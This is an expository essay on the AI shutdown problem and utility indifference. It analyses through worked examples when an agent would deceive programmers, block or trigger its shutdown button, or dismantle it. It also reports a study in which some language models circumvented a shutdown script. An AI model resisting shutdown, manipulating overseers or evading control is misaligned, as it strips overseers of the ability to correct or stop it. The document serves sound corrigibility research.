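# Indifference to shutdown when an agent learns finer-grained information

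## Indifference to a shutdown button, and what it means to learn more

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley states the problem in this form in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it earlier, in *Corrigibility* (2015), as a small formal model of corrigibility, the broader property of cooperating with what an agent's makers regard as a correction. They did not expect real agents to have literal buttons.

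One family of proposals is meant to make the agent indifferent to the shutdown button. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's goals, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. An agent is indifferent if, given what it knows, its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Most of the difficulty comes from the dependence on what the agent knows, because an agent that is indifferent today may learn something tomorrow that makes its expected utility differ between the two cases.

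### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues ask for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
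5. Otherwise it maximises its normal utility function, which is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their own goals.

In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five conditions. Later work has clarified the problem but not settled it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, maximised as a discounted sum, can satisfy all five across a class of decision problems in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal and claims that this method satisfies every condition except the one about subagents, for which it offers an extension.

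Experiments suggest that shutdown resistance is a practical worry as well as a theoretical one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests models on more realistic material by replaying recorded agent runs and inserting shutdown requests at different points. None of this shows that language models resist because they are maximising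 expected utility, so that part of the argument depends on theory.

### Why the two cases must be worth the same

The obvious design gives the agent two utility functions, a normal one that applies while the button is unpressed and a shutdown one that applies once it is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that one is likely to offer more expected utility than the other, which would give the agent a motive to seize control of the button.

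Some arithmetic makes the motive concrete. Suppose continuing is worth V and shutdown is worth S. The chance of a press is p if the agent leaves things alone. By deceiving its programmers, say, the agent can lower that chance by d, at a cost k that it bears only if it goes on running. Deception then changes its expected utility by

d(V − k − S) − (1 − p)k.

If V = 10, S = 0, p = 0.5, d = 0.4 and k = 1, the change is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the agent deceives. If S is instead 10, so that shutdown is worth as much as continuing, the change is −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, and deception leaves the agent worse off. Soares and colleagues prove the general version in their first theorem. Whenever the agent has a manipulative option of this sort, there is a threshold for the value of shutdown below which manipulation is worthwhile.

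The second theorem covers the opposite case. If the agent values shutdown too highly, it will give up other things it values to get the button pressed. This is dangerous even in a machine one wants to be able to switch off, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to convince the programmers to press it.

Soares and colleagues note that a rough match is enough when manipulation is difficult, but that the match must become closer as manipulation gets easier. Manipulation is presumably easy for a capable agent. Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from weaker premises, since his theorem does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. He assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks one step ahead and has no objection to tampering as such. In situations where tampering alters only the chance of a press, such an agent will reliably try to prevent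 the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause it if it prefers the pressed one. He also points out that indifference is fragile, because if an agent is indifferent between two options, improving one of them by any amount creates a preference.

The remedy is to add utility, called the compensation, to the pressed case until it is worth as much as the unpressed case. Armstrong (2010) proposed this technique in *Utility indifference*, and Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it in *Human Control* as a finely tuned compensatory reward. Because the compensation adds the same constant to every outcome in the pressed case, it changes the agent's attitude to the press without changing which action is best afterwards, so the agent still shuts down.

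### States, cells and gaps

A state is a full description of one way the world might be, for all the agent knows. A partition divides the states into groups, called cells, whose members the agent cannot tell apart. A refinement of a partition splits some of its cells into smaller ones, and so gives the agent more information.

An agent may be able to identify the exact state from a piece of news in some cases and learn nothing new in others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark are eating barbecue, and each may have a clean or a messy face, which makes eight states. Cathy sees the other two faces but not her own, so her partition has four cells of two states each. Suppose the cook speaks up whenever at least one face is messy. If Jennifer and Mark are both clean, Cathy can tell whether her own face is messy by whether the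 cook speaks, so that cell splits in two. Her other three cells stay whole because in those she could already see a messy face.

A signal is anything the agent observes that gives information about the state. Some signals reveal which cell the state is in, as the cook's does, while noisy ones only shift the probabilities. The conditional expectation of a quantity, given a signal, is its average over the states that remain possible, weighted by the agent's updated probabilities.

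The raw gap is the agent's expected utility from continuing minus its expected utility from being shut down, before any compensation. The residual gap is the compensation minus the raw gap. If the residual gap is positive, a button press would raise the agent's expected utility. If it is negative, preventing the press would raise it. If it is zero, the agent is indifferent.

### A coin and a fixed compensation

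The payoffs in this example come from a coin toss in Soares and colleagues. The fixed compensation and the calculations based on it are an added illustration, not a published result. Continuing is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Shutdown is worth 0 either way. Someone outside the agent's control decides whether to press the button, independently of the coin.

Before the toss, continuing is worth 5 on average, so the raw gap is 5. The programmers fix the compensation at 5, which makes the residual gap zero and the agent indifferent.

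Once the agent sees how the coin landed, it is no longer indifferent to the button, even though its utility function hasn't changed. On heads, the raw gap is 10 and the compensation is still 5, so the residual gap is −5. The agent would sacrifice up to 5 units of utility to ensure that the button is not pressed when it otherwise certainly would be. On tails, the raw gap is 0 and the residual gap is +5, so the agent would sacrifice up to 5 units to have the button pressed.

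A compensation that follows the coin, paying 10 on heads and 0 on tails, removes both incentives:

| What the agent knows | Raw gap | Fixed compensation | Residual gap | Compensation that follows the coin | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 on average | 0 |
| Heads | 10 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

The two schemes are indistinguishable in the top row, so an inspector who tested the agent before the toss would find it equally indifferent under both.

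The agent can lose its indifference without seeing the coin. If its probability of heads is q, the raw gap is 10q and the residual gap under the fixed scheme is 5 − 10q, which is zero only when q is exactly one half. A signal that is right 80% of the time moves q from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, which changes the residual gap from zero to −3 or +3. Information unrelated to the coin doesn't change q, so it doesn't change the residual gap either.

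The two figures must cancel. If the agent is indifferent now and has already allowed for how it will use the signal, its residual gaps after the possible signals must average to zero. So if one signal would make it want to prevent a button press, another must make it want to cause one. A compensation that depends on the coin's outcome avoids this because it gives statewise indifference, meaning a residual gap of zero in every state. The average gap then stays zero whatever the agent learns.

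Soares and colleagues raised a more concrete version of this worry. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown may then win the lottery. Continuing is now worth a great deal by its normal utility function, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its fortunes collapse instead, it may try to get the button pressed to avoid the loss. They add that the programmers may not know the right compensation when they build the agent, since it depends on what the agent will be able to achieve.

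### Indifferent now, indifferent later, and prepared

Three questions about an agent with a shutdown button are easy to confuse: whether it is indifferent to shutdown now, whether it will be indifferent after receiving a given signal, and whether it will prepare now for what it expects to learn.

A fixed compensation of 5 makes the agent indifferent now, because this requires only that the residual gap average to zero overall. To remain indifferent after a signal, the agent needs the expected gap given that signal to be zero too, and the same compensation doesn't achieve this for any signal that carries information about the coin.

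New information does not always make an agent more resistant to shutdown. Thorstad observes that a human request to shut down is evidence that continuing might end in disaster. An agent with some concern for human preferences would then value continuing less, so the raw gap would shrink. He concludes that Thornley's theorem cannot by itself establish that dangerous agents would resist shutdown, because one must also assume that they would ignore or misread such requests. The point is fair, but a fixed compensation still fails to keep the agent indifferent, because when the raw gap shrinks and the compensation stays the same, the agent begins to want the button pressed. Thorstad could accept this result, since he drops the requirement that agents not cause their own shutdown, but it violates the 2015 desiderata.

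Preparation is the subtlest of the three matters because an agent can have reason to prepare while it is still indifferent to the press. In the coin example, suppose the agent is offered a device before the toss that will let it block or trigger the press afterwards. Without the device, its expected utility is 5, whatever the chance of a press. With the device, it will block the press on heads and get 10, and trigger it on tails and get the compensation of 5, for an average of 7.5. So before the toss, the agent would give up as much as 2.5 in utility for the device, even though it is still indifferent to the press. If the compensation instead depends on how the coin lands, the agent gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails with or without a press, so the device adds nothing to its expected utility.

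An agent that is indifferent to shutdown at the moment of decision may still behave badly beforehand. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines compensation equal to what the agent would expect to receive once it reaches the situation where people can press the button. If avoiding that situation would leave the agent slightly worse off, it stays and accepts shutdown. But the button's parts might be useful for something else, and then even a slight benefit would lead the agent to dismantle the button. Carey and Everitt identify a different problem, which is that such an agent plans as though no shutdown instruction will come and so fails to make the preparations it should. For example, it may build subagents that do not obey shutdown instructions.

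### Why paying the average resembles an imperfect hedge

Economists call a sure amount of money the certainty equivalent of a gamble if a person is indifferent between the two (Henderson and Hobson, 2004, *Utility Indifference Pricing*). The compensation of 5 plays a similar role, as a sure amount of utility set against a gamble that pays 10 or 0.

A trader will owe a customer 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The trader puts 5 in a drawer, which covers the debt on average. After heads the trader is 5 short, and after tails the trader has 5 left over. These amounts match the agent's residual gaps exactly, with the money in the drawer corresponding to the compensation and the debt to the raw gap. A proper hedge would be ten tickets that each pay 1 on heads and nothing on tails. If nobody sells such tickets and the trader can hold only cash, the market is incomplete,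 meaning that its assets cannot reproduce every pattern of payoffs across the states. A compensation that the programmers fix in advance is like cash because it pays the same on heads and tails.

New information can likewise upset a balance among many traders in an incomplete market. Gottardi and Rahi (2013), in *Risk sharing and retrading in incomplete markets*, study traders who have finished trading and now agree on what a little more of each asset is worth. They agree on average over the states, but their valuations given the true state typically differ, and news that reveals this difference gives them a reason to trade again. Gottardi and Rahi's theorem identifies which news gives them such a reason and which does not.

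The parallel with the button is an interpretation, and neither Gottardi and Rahi nor Soares and colleagues draw it. It is also imperfect. A market balance holds between several people, whereas the button's balance holds between two possible futures of a single agent. When news upsets the market balance, the traders trade again by mutual consent. An agent whose residual gap has opened up has no one to trade with, but it can interfere with the button.

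## What incomplete markets show about balances struck before news arrives

In Gottardi and Rahi's model, what the assets pay in each state determines which news makes traders trade again. The same algebra determines what an agent with a shutdown button can learn without losing its indifference.

### Traders who agree on average

The model has two dates and a single consumption good. Two or more traders exchange assets at the first date. At the second date, one of S states occurs, and state s has probability π_s. Each trader then consumes an endowment that depends on the state, plus the payoff from their assets. The payoff matrix R has a row for each state and a column for each asset, so row r_s lists what every asset pays in state s. No asset's payoffs can be replicated by a combination of the others. With J assets, markets are complete when J = S and incomplete when J < S.

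The traders are risk-averse, so an extra unit of consumption matters more to them in states where they have little. Each trader adjusts a portfolio until a little more of any asset is worth exactly its price. Since they all face the same prices, they end up valuing each asset equally. For any two traders, let d_s be the difference between what an extra unit of consumption in state s is worth to one and what it is worth to the other, measured in first-date consumption. Equal valuations then mean that, summing over all states,

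Σ π_s d_s r_s = 0.

This gives one equation for each asset. With as many assets as states, the equations force d_s to be zero in every state. With fewer assets, d_s can be positive in some states and negative in others, as long as the differences sum to zero when weighted by probability and each asset's payoff.

One of Gottardi and Rahi's examples has three equally likely states and two assets. The first asset pays 1 in s1 and in s2, and the second pays 1 in s3 only. A farmer and a fisher, who are not in the original example, can trade these assets. The farmer values an extra unit of consumption at 1 in s1 and 3 in s2, the fisher values it at 3 in s1 and 1 in s2, and both value it at 2 in s3. Both value the first asset at (1 + 3)/3 = 4/3, so neither wants to trade it. They would both gain if the farmer gave up consumption in s1 in return for some of the fisher's consumption in s2, but neither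 asset pays differently in those two states.

If the farmer and the fisher learn that the state is s1, the first asset is worth 1 to the farmer and 3 to the fisher, so they trade. If they learn only that the state is s1 or s2, the asset is worth 2 to both, so they have no reason to trade.

### Which states belong together

An equal-valuation event is a minimal set of states on which the traders' valuations still agree, whatever their endowments. The traders go on agreeing if they learn that the true state lies in such a set, but typically stop agreeing if they learn that it lies in a smaller part of the set.

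One can find these events with some linear algebra, without knowing anything about the traders. When the states are divided into groups, the rows of R in group k, treated as vectors, span a subspace L_k, which contains every vector made by scaling those rows and adding them up. The subspaces are linearly independent if vectors drawn one from each can sum to zero only when all of them are zero. Gottardi and Rahi prove that, among the divisions with linearly independent subspaces, exactly one has the most groups. They call it the equal-valuation partition.

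An easier way to check a candidate set of states uses the weightings of the rows of R that make them sum to zero. The set is an equal-valuation event, or a union of several, exactly when, for every such weighting, the weighted rows inside the set also sum to zero. In the three-state example, the rows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only combination that sums to zero is the first row minus the second, or a multiple of that, so {s1, s2} is one equal-valuation event and {s3} is another.

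In a second example, a firm will have a cash flow of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in states s1, s2, s3 and s4 respectively. It has issued debt with a face value of 2, which pays 1, 2, 2 or 2, and shareholders get the remainder, which is 0, 0, 1 or 2. If traders can hold only the debt and the shares, the payoffs in s2 are twice those in s1, and the payoffs in s2 and s4 add up to twice those in s3. These two relations put all four states in one event. If traders can also hold a riskless asset that pays 1 in every state, only the relation among s2, s3 and s4 remains, so the partition becomes {s1} and {s2, s3, s4}. Traders can then insure against s1 alone by buying two riskless assets and selling one unit of debt, a portfolio that pays 1 in s1 and nothing in the other states.

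Such structure is unusual. Suppose that any J rows of R are linearly independent, as they would be if the payoffs were picked at random. Then, if markets are incomplete, the only equal-valuation event is the whole set of states. Informative news is therefore sure to leave the traders content only if the assets happen to have the right payoffs for it, or if someone has designed them that way.

### News that restarts trade

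Theorem 3.1 in Gottardi and Rahi's paper shows that valuations agree on average within each equal-valuation event, not only over all states. The proof splits the sum Σ π_s d_s r_s into one partial sum per event, each lying in its own subspace L_k. The partial sums add to zero and the subspaces are linearly independent, so each partial sum must be zero.

Theorem 3.2 is the converse, and holds for a generic set of endowments, meaning one that is open and dense. An arbitrarily small change can make exceptional endowments ordinary, but ordinary endowments stay ordinary under every small enough change. The farmer and the fisher would be an exceptional pair if they valued consumption identically in s1 and in s2. They would then have no reason to trade on learning which state had occurred, but a small change to either one's harvest would normally give them a reason.

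Theorem 4.1 extends the result to all signals, including noisy ones. A signal that shifts probability only between equal-valuation events never leads to new trade. If at least one value of the signal changes the relative probabilities of states inside an event, then for generic endowments, whichever equilibrium the traders have reached, at least one value makes them trade again. In the three-state example, a signal that distinguishes {s1, s2} from {s3} never leads to new trade, but one that distinguishes {s1} from {s2, s3} generically does, because it changes the odds of s1 against s2.

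Blume, Coury and Easley (2006), in *Information, trade and incomplete markets*, had already shown that news generically causes trade when the available securities cannot cover every risk. Their result requires a signal that can move the probabilities of all the states independently, and it excludes signals that rule out any state. Gottardi and Rahi use a much weaker condition. For an event with S_k states whose rows span J_k dimensions, it is enough that the signal produces more than S_k − J_k linearly independent sets of probabilities within that event. The event {s1, s2} has two states and one dimension, so two independent sets are enough, and a signal that singles out s1 produces them.

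### Balances that survive any news

Some allocations leave traders with no reason to trade when news arrives. *Information, trade and common knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives the classic result. It starts from a Pareto-optimal allocation, in which no further trade could help one trader without hurting another. It also assumes that traders are risk-averse, that they interpret new evidence in the same way, and that when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it. Private information then cannot lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. The only remaining motive would be to win a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side reveals that the bet is a bad one. Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

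Milgrom and Stokey give an exact condition under which a public announcement does not start trade. The traders may start from different beliefs about the state, but they must agree on how much more likely the announcement is in one state than in another. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes how a more general kind of public news can start trade. Alice and Bob each own 5 units of the good in all three states, so they are fully insured. The news offers two candidate sets of probabilities for the states, rather than reporting that some event has occurred. Alice adopts one set and Bob adopts the other. She then gives one state a probability of 0.405 and he gives it 0.375, so they have a reason to bet on it.

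Complete markets produce a Pareto-optimal allocation and, in the earlier equation, make d_s zero in every state, so there is no hidden disagreement for news to reveal. The counterpart for the shutdown button is statewise indifference, under which no signal can reveal a preference about shutdown.

Markets can be complete with far fewer assets than states if traders can trade repeatedly as information arrives. HET Website's *Completing Markets* gives an example with four final states and two assets. The first asset pays 1 in s1 and s3 and nothing in s2 and s4, while the second pays 1 in every state. Traders first learn whether the state is in {s1, s2} or in {s3, s4}, and later learn the state itself.

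The example gives no probabilities, so suppose that the two branches are equally likely, that the risky asset pays with probability 0.75 on the first branch and 0.25 on the second, and that its price is its expected payoff. A trader who wants 1 in s1 and nothing elsewhere buys 1.5 units of the risky asset and owes 0.375 units of the safe one. On the second branch, this portfolio is worth 0.375 − 0.375 = 0, and the trader closes it. On the first branch, it is worth 1.125 − 0.375 = 0.75, which the trader uses to buy one unit of the risky asset, which pays 1 in s1 and 0 in s2. The trader could not get these payoffs by buying a portfolio at the start and leaving it unchanged.

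This strategy depends on prices. If the risky asset were worth 0.5 on both branches, every initial portfolio would be worth the same on each, so the trader could not move money from one branch to the other. Kreps (1982), in *Multiperiod Securities and the Efficient Allocation of Risk*, gives a general condition that, at every point where information arrives, the vectors of asset prices on the branches ahead must be linearly independent. There must therefore be at least as many assets as branches leaving any one point. Kreps works through a case with six states and two securities, in which traders learn the state in three steps with at most two possible pieces of news at each. The two securities are enough under one set of prices but not under another, because two of the price vectors in the second set are proportional.

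Kreps also shows that failures of the second kind are rare. With enough securities for the branching, almost any choice of payoffs gives an equilibrium with complete markets, provided that an equilibrium would exist if traders could buy claims on every contingency. But the number of securities needed depends on the details of how news arrives, and he writes that finding its true value "defies the imagination".

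Duffie and Huang (1985), in *Implementing Arrow-Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading of Few Long-Lived Securities*, compare two ways of learning which of five final states has occurred. Traders need only three securities if the news comes in steps with at most three possible outcomes each, but five if it comes all at once. In their general theory, the number of securities needed is one more than the "martingale multiplicity" of the information, roughly the number of independent sources of uncertainty that can resolve at the same moment.

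A market that is complete for one flow of information may be incomplete for another. *Martingale representation property in progressively enlarged filtrations* (2012) notes that a market generally stops being complete when traders receive extra information. It describes a standard market that loses completeness when traders also observe a default of a certain type, and regains it if they can buy two bonds exposed to that default. *Filtration shrinkage, the structure of deflators, and failure of market completeness* (2019) shows that removing information can also make a market incomplete, by constructing one that is complete under a rich flow of information but incomplete under a poorer one.

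### Fitting a compensation to the raw gap

The translation from markets to the shutdown button and all the calculations based on it are original derivations, not published results.

Suppose programmers can make the compensation depend on certain features of the world. Each feature takes the place of an asset and supplies a column of R. The programmers choose a weight for each feature, so the compensations available to them are exactly those in the span of R. A fixed compensation is the case with one feature, which equals 1 in every state.

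Write g_s for the raw gap in state s, c_s for the compensation and e_s = c_s − g_s for the residual gap. If the raw gap is in the span of R, the programmers can match it in every state. Otherwise they must settle for an approximation, and a natural choice is the compensation that minimises the expected squared residual gap, Σ π_s e_s². At the minimum, a small change in the weight on any feature makes no difference to first order, so

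Σ π_s e_s r_s = 0.

This is the equation for the traders' equal valuations, with the residual gap replacing the difference between two traders. The proof of Theorem 3.1 therefore applies unchanged, and the equation holds separately within each equal-valuation event of R.

Suppose that some combination of features equals 1 in every state, so a constant compensation is available. Adding up the equations in that combination gives Σ π_s e_s = 0 within each equal-valuation event. The mean residual gap is therefore zero on every such event, and an agent that learns which event it is in stays indifferent to the button. The constant matters because if every feature were zero in some state, the programmers could offer nothing there, and the residual gap would be the raw gap with its sign reversed.

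In finance this method is ordinary hedging. *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (2026) describes a bank that can't fully hedge a derivative and prices it by minimising the expected squared error. With a single trading period, the bank can do this by solving linear equations. The criterion penalises both a systematic shortfall and the variance of the error. *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (Hanetho, 2026) describes the solution geometrically, as the orthogonal projection of the debt onto the set of payoffs that trading can produce.

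The indifference depends on squaring the gap. If the programmers minimised the expected absolute residual gap instead, they would be fitting a median rather than a mean, and the average residual gap could be far from zero.

A cap on the compensation can also upset the balance. Hanetho points out that when hedges must stay within bounds, the set of available payoffs is no longer a linear space, and the best hedge is only the nearest point in a bounded region. The first-order equations for the button can therefore fail wherever the cap binds. Programmers might well want a cap, since it is odd to promise a machine a very large reward for being switched off.

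### Three states and two features

Suppose the three states in the market are equally likely, with raw gaps of 6 in s1, 2 in s2 and 5 in s3. One feature equals 1 in s1 and s2, and the other equals 1 in s3, so the compensation must be the same in s1 as in s2. The best fit for those two states is 4, the average of their gaps. In s3 the programmers can match the raw gap of 5 exactly.

| State | Raw gap | Compensation | Residual gap |
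|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| s2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| s3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The residual gaps equal the differences between the farmer and the fisher, and news affects them in the same way. The average gap is zero if the agent learns either that the state is in {s1, s2} or that it is s3. If the agent learns that the state is s1, the gap is −2 and it wants to prevent the button from being pressed. If it learns instead that the state is s2 or s3, the average gap is (2 + 0)/2 = +1 and it wants the button pressed.

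A noisy signal can also be harmless. If an alarm goes off with probability 0.9 in s1 and s2 and 0.2 in s3, hearing it makes s3 much less likely but leaves s1 and s2 equally likely, so the agent remains indifferent. If the alarm instead goes off with probability 0.75 in s1, 0.25 in s2 and 0.5 in s3, the residual gap becomes −2/3 when the agent hears it and +2/3 when it doesn't.

With an absolute-value criterion, any compensation between 2 and 6 would have done equally well across s1 and s2 together, because the two errors add up to 4 throughout that range, but only a compensation of 4 makes the agent indifferent.

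### A weaker test for the button

Indifference to the button requires only that the mean residual gap be zero. This is a weaker condition than traders continuing to agree about every asset, so more kinds of news can preserve it. Learning that an event has occurred leaves the mean residual gap at zero for every possible raw gap if and only if the event's indicator is in the span of R. The indicator equals 1 in the states belonging to the event and 0 elsewhere.

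If a combination of features equals the indicator, the same combination of first-order equations makes the residual gap average to zero on the event. For the converse, suppose the indicator is not in the span, and let the raw gap be what remains of the indicator after the best fit. The best compensation for that raw gap is zero, so the residual gap averages to less than zero on the event. Some raw gaps may still balance by coincidence, but they must satisfy one extra equation, which almost any small change to them would violate. This corresponds to the role of generic endowments in the market theorems.

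For noisy signals, the test is whether the signal's probability, as a function of the state, is in the span. The alarm with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 passes because its probability is the same in s1 and s2.

When a constant compensation is available, every equal-valuation event passes this test. Other events may pass too. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the raw gap is 5 if they land differently and 3 if they match. The compensation can include a constant, an amount that depends on the first coin, and an amount that depends on the second, but no amount that depends on the combination. The best fit is a constant 4, which leaves a residual gap of −1 if the coins differ and +1 if they match.

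The only equal-valuation event here is the whole set of four states, so traders facing the same structure would generally trade again after seeing one coin. Yet an agent that sees one coin remains indifferent to the button, because the other coin is still equally likely to match or differ, and it loses that indifference only when it sees both. A programmer who tests each piece of news separately could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent will stay indifferent after learning both.

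The result on repeated trading also applies here. If the programmers see the first coin before the second lands, they can revise the compensation to follow the second coin, in a direction that depends on the first. The compensation is then exactly 5 or 3 as needed, so the residual gap is zero in all four states. A constant and one feature are enough because each step brings one of only two possible pieces of news. If both coins land at once, the programmers cannot revise the compensation between them. Recomputing the compensation at every history (the sequence of actions and observations so far) is the limiting case of this approach.

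### What it is worth to control the button

An agent that expects to learn something may want to control the shutdown button beforehand, and the residual gaps determine how much that control is worth.

Suppose the button is pressed with probability p, whatever the state and whatever the agent learns, so the press carries no information. Suppose also that the mean residual gap is zero before the signal arrives. Let m be the agent's expected residual gap after a given signal. Measured against never being shut down, leaving the button alone is worth pm. If the agent controls the button, it triggers the press when m is positive and blocks it when m is negative, which is worth max(m, 0) = (m + |m|)/2.

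Now average over the signals. Because m averages to zero, so does pm, and leaving the button alone is worth nothing on average. Control is therefore worth

½ E|m|,

which is half the expected absolute residual gap. The probability of a press drops out. For the single coin with a fixed compensation, m is −5 or +5 and the formula gives 2.5, the price that the agent would pay for a device to block or trigger the press.

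The three-state example gives the following values:

| What the agent will learn | Residual gaps | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| {s1, s2} or {s3} | 0, 0 | 0 |
| {s1} or {s2, s3} | −2, +1 | 2/3 |
| {s2} or {s1, s3} | +2, −1 | 2/3 |
| The exact state | −2, +2, 0 | 2/3 |

The noisy alarm that favours s1 over s2 makes control worth 1/3. The three signals in the middle rows each separate one state from the other two, so by any usual measure they carry equal amounts of information. Two of them give the agent a reason to want the button and the third doesn't, so how much an agent learns is a poor guide to how much it will care about shutdown.

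Still, if one signal refines another, control is always worth at least as much with the finer signal. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. Each residual gap under the coarse signal is an average of the gaps under the finer one, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel until the agent can tell the cases apart. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) uses the same step to prove that a more informative signal never lowers the expected value of a convex function of a person's beliefs.

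The increase can be zero. In the table, once the agent knows whether the state is in {s1} or {s2, s3}, learning the exact state adds nothing, because the gaps in s2 and s3 are +2 and 0 and the agent has no reason to block a press in either.

The assumption that the press carries no information affects how much control is worth. Suppose the agent will learn the exact state, and the operator also knows it and presses only in s2. The agent then already gets the +2 it would have arranged, so control is worth nothing. If the operator instead presses only in s1, the agent loses 2 there when it could have avoided the press, and control is worth 4/3.

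### Where the analogy stops

The traders in Gottardi and Rahi's model settle their portfolios expecting nothing further to happen before the state occurs, and then a public signal surprises them. An artificial agent, by contrast, may know that it is about to learn something, so it can value control of the button in advance. The traders also all receive the signal together, whereas an agent may learn things that its programmers don't know, in which case nobody can correct the compensation.

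Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, study public news that arrives before trading and find that it can make everyone better off or everyone worse off. News helps traders choose better portfolios, but it also prevents them from insuring against whatever it reveals. For example, nobody can buy fire insurance once everyone knows whose house will burn. A single agent deciding about its own shutdown button doesn't trade with others, so news can't harm it in this way. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) states the familiar rule that information is always valuable to someone who maximises expected utility. But when an agent's compensation is badly fitted, part of that value comes from knowing when to interfere with the button.

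Prices and self-interest bring the traders' valuations together, but nothing comparable matches a compensation to a raw gap. The programmers must do that themselves, so they need to know the probabilities and the raw gaps.

The most important difference is that the traders cannot influence the state, whereas an agent often can through its choice of action. In the three-state example, if the agent raises the probability of s2 by 0.1 and lowers that of s1 by the same amount, the mean residual gap rises from zero to 0.4. The agent then wants the button pressed, even though it has received no signal.

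## Armstrong's 2010 scheme: indifference to a random event

Armstrong's 2010 scheme, the first formal scheme for indifference, gives the agent a separate compensation for each possible history of the world, so nothing the agent learns before the button press can end its indifference. Arbital describes Armstrong's report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, but it attributes to the report a formula that Armstrong didn't give, in which the agent keeps recalculating an offset.

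In the motivating case, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a blog post on the same idea, Armstrong gives example probabilities. An AI that ignores the person has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. Taking control of the person first complicates the plan and raises that chance to 2%. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as taking over, ignoring the person is the better plan, and the explosives still work when people need them.

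### A compensation for each history

Let X be a random event with outcome 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. In the detonator case, X = 1 sets off the explosives. Armstrong groups together possible worlds that share the same history up to X. This history includes everything that has happened in the world, not just the agent's own actions and observations.

Each group E has a part E1, where X = 1, and a part E0, where X = 0. Write u for the agent's original utility function, and U(E1) and U(E0) for its averages over the two parts, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities. The new utility function v is

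v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) for worlds in E1,

and v = u for all other worlds, including those in which X never takes place. If X = 1 stands for a press, the amount added is the raw gap within that group. The compensation therefore equals the raw gap in every group, which is statewise indifference with each history treated as a state.

Proposition 2.2 in Armstrong's report confirms this. The average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), and the average over E0 was already U(E0).

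Theorem 2.3 adds that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. In the proof, worlds in the same group are identical until X occurs, so anything the agent observes before X rules out either the whole group or none of it. Every surviving group is therefore still balanced. In the terms of the market theorem, the groups resemble equal-valuation events that no news can split.

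Suppose E0 contains two equally likely worlds, worth 10 and 0, and the compensation has raised the value of every world in E1 to 5. If evidence then eliminated only the world worth 0, E0 would be worth 10 and E1 would still be worth 5, so the agent would no longer be indifferent. Such evidence would have to reveal something about events after X. But a reliable forecast of those events would itself be part of the history, and the worlds in which the agent received it would form a separate group with its own compensation.

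Since every group is worth U(E0) to the agent regardless of p, the agent acts as though X were certain to be 0. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that programmers could get the same behaviour by setting the agent's prior probability of X = 1 to zero. Armstrong agreed but preferred to change the utility function, because an agent with that prior would still prefer X = 0 and, if X came out as 1, would have observed something it believed impossible. The commenter also doubted that the scheme would achieve much, because an AI that disregarded the explosives would still try to avoid other ways of being stopped, and would appear cooperative until it could survive them all. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small.

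The agent acts as though X will be 0, which also explains why it fails to prepare for shutdown in the way Carey and Everitt describe. It has no reason to avoid an earlier action that does damage only in worlds where X = 1, because the compensation rises to offset that damage.

### Balance in every group and balance on average

Lemma 3.1 concerns sets of groups. If v is balanced in each group, it is also balanced in any union of them, provided that X is independent of everything before it. Independence means that X = 1 takes the same fraction p of every group. The groups then have the same relative weights among the worlds where X = 1 as among the worlds where X = 0, so equal values within each group produce equal averages overall. (The printed proof has a few slips, such as p − 1 for 1 − p, which don't affect the result.)

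The converse is false, and Armstrong's first attempt at the scheme, which used a single compensation for all worlds with X = 1, failed for this reason. Nick Bostrom objected with an example of four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. Adding a compensation of 1 to each X = 1 world makes the averages equal. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, it compares 2 with 1 and prefers X = 0.

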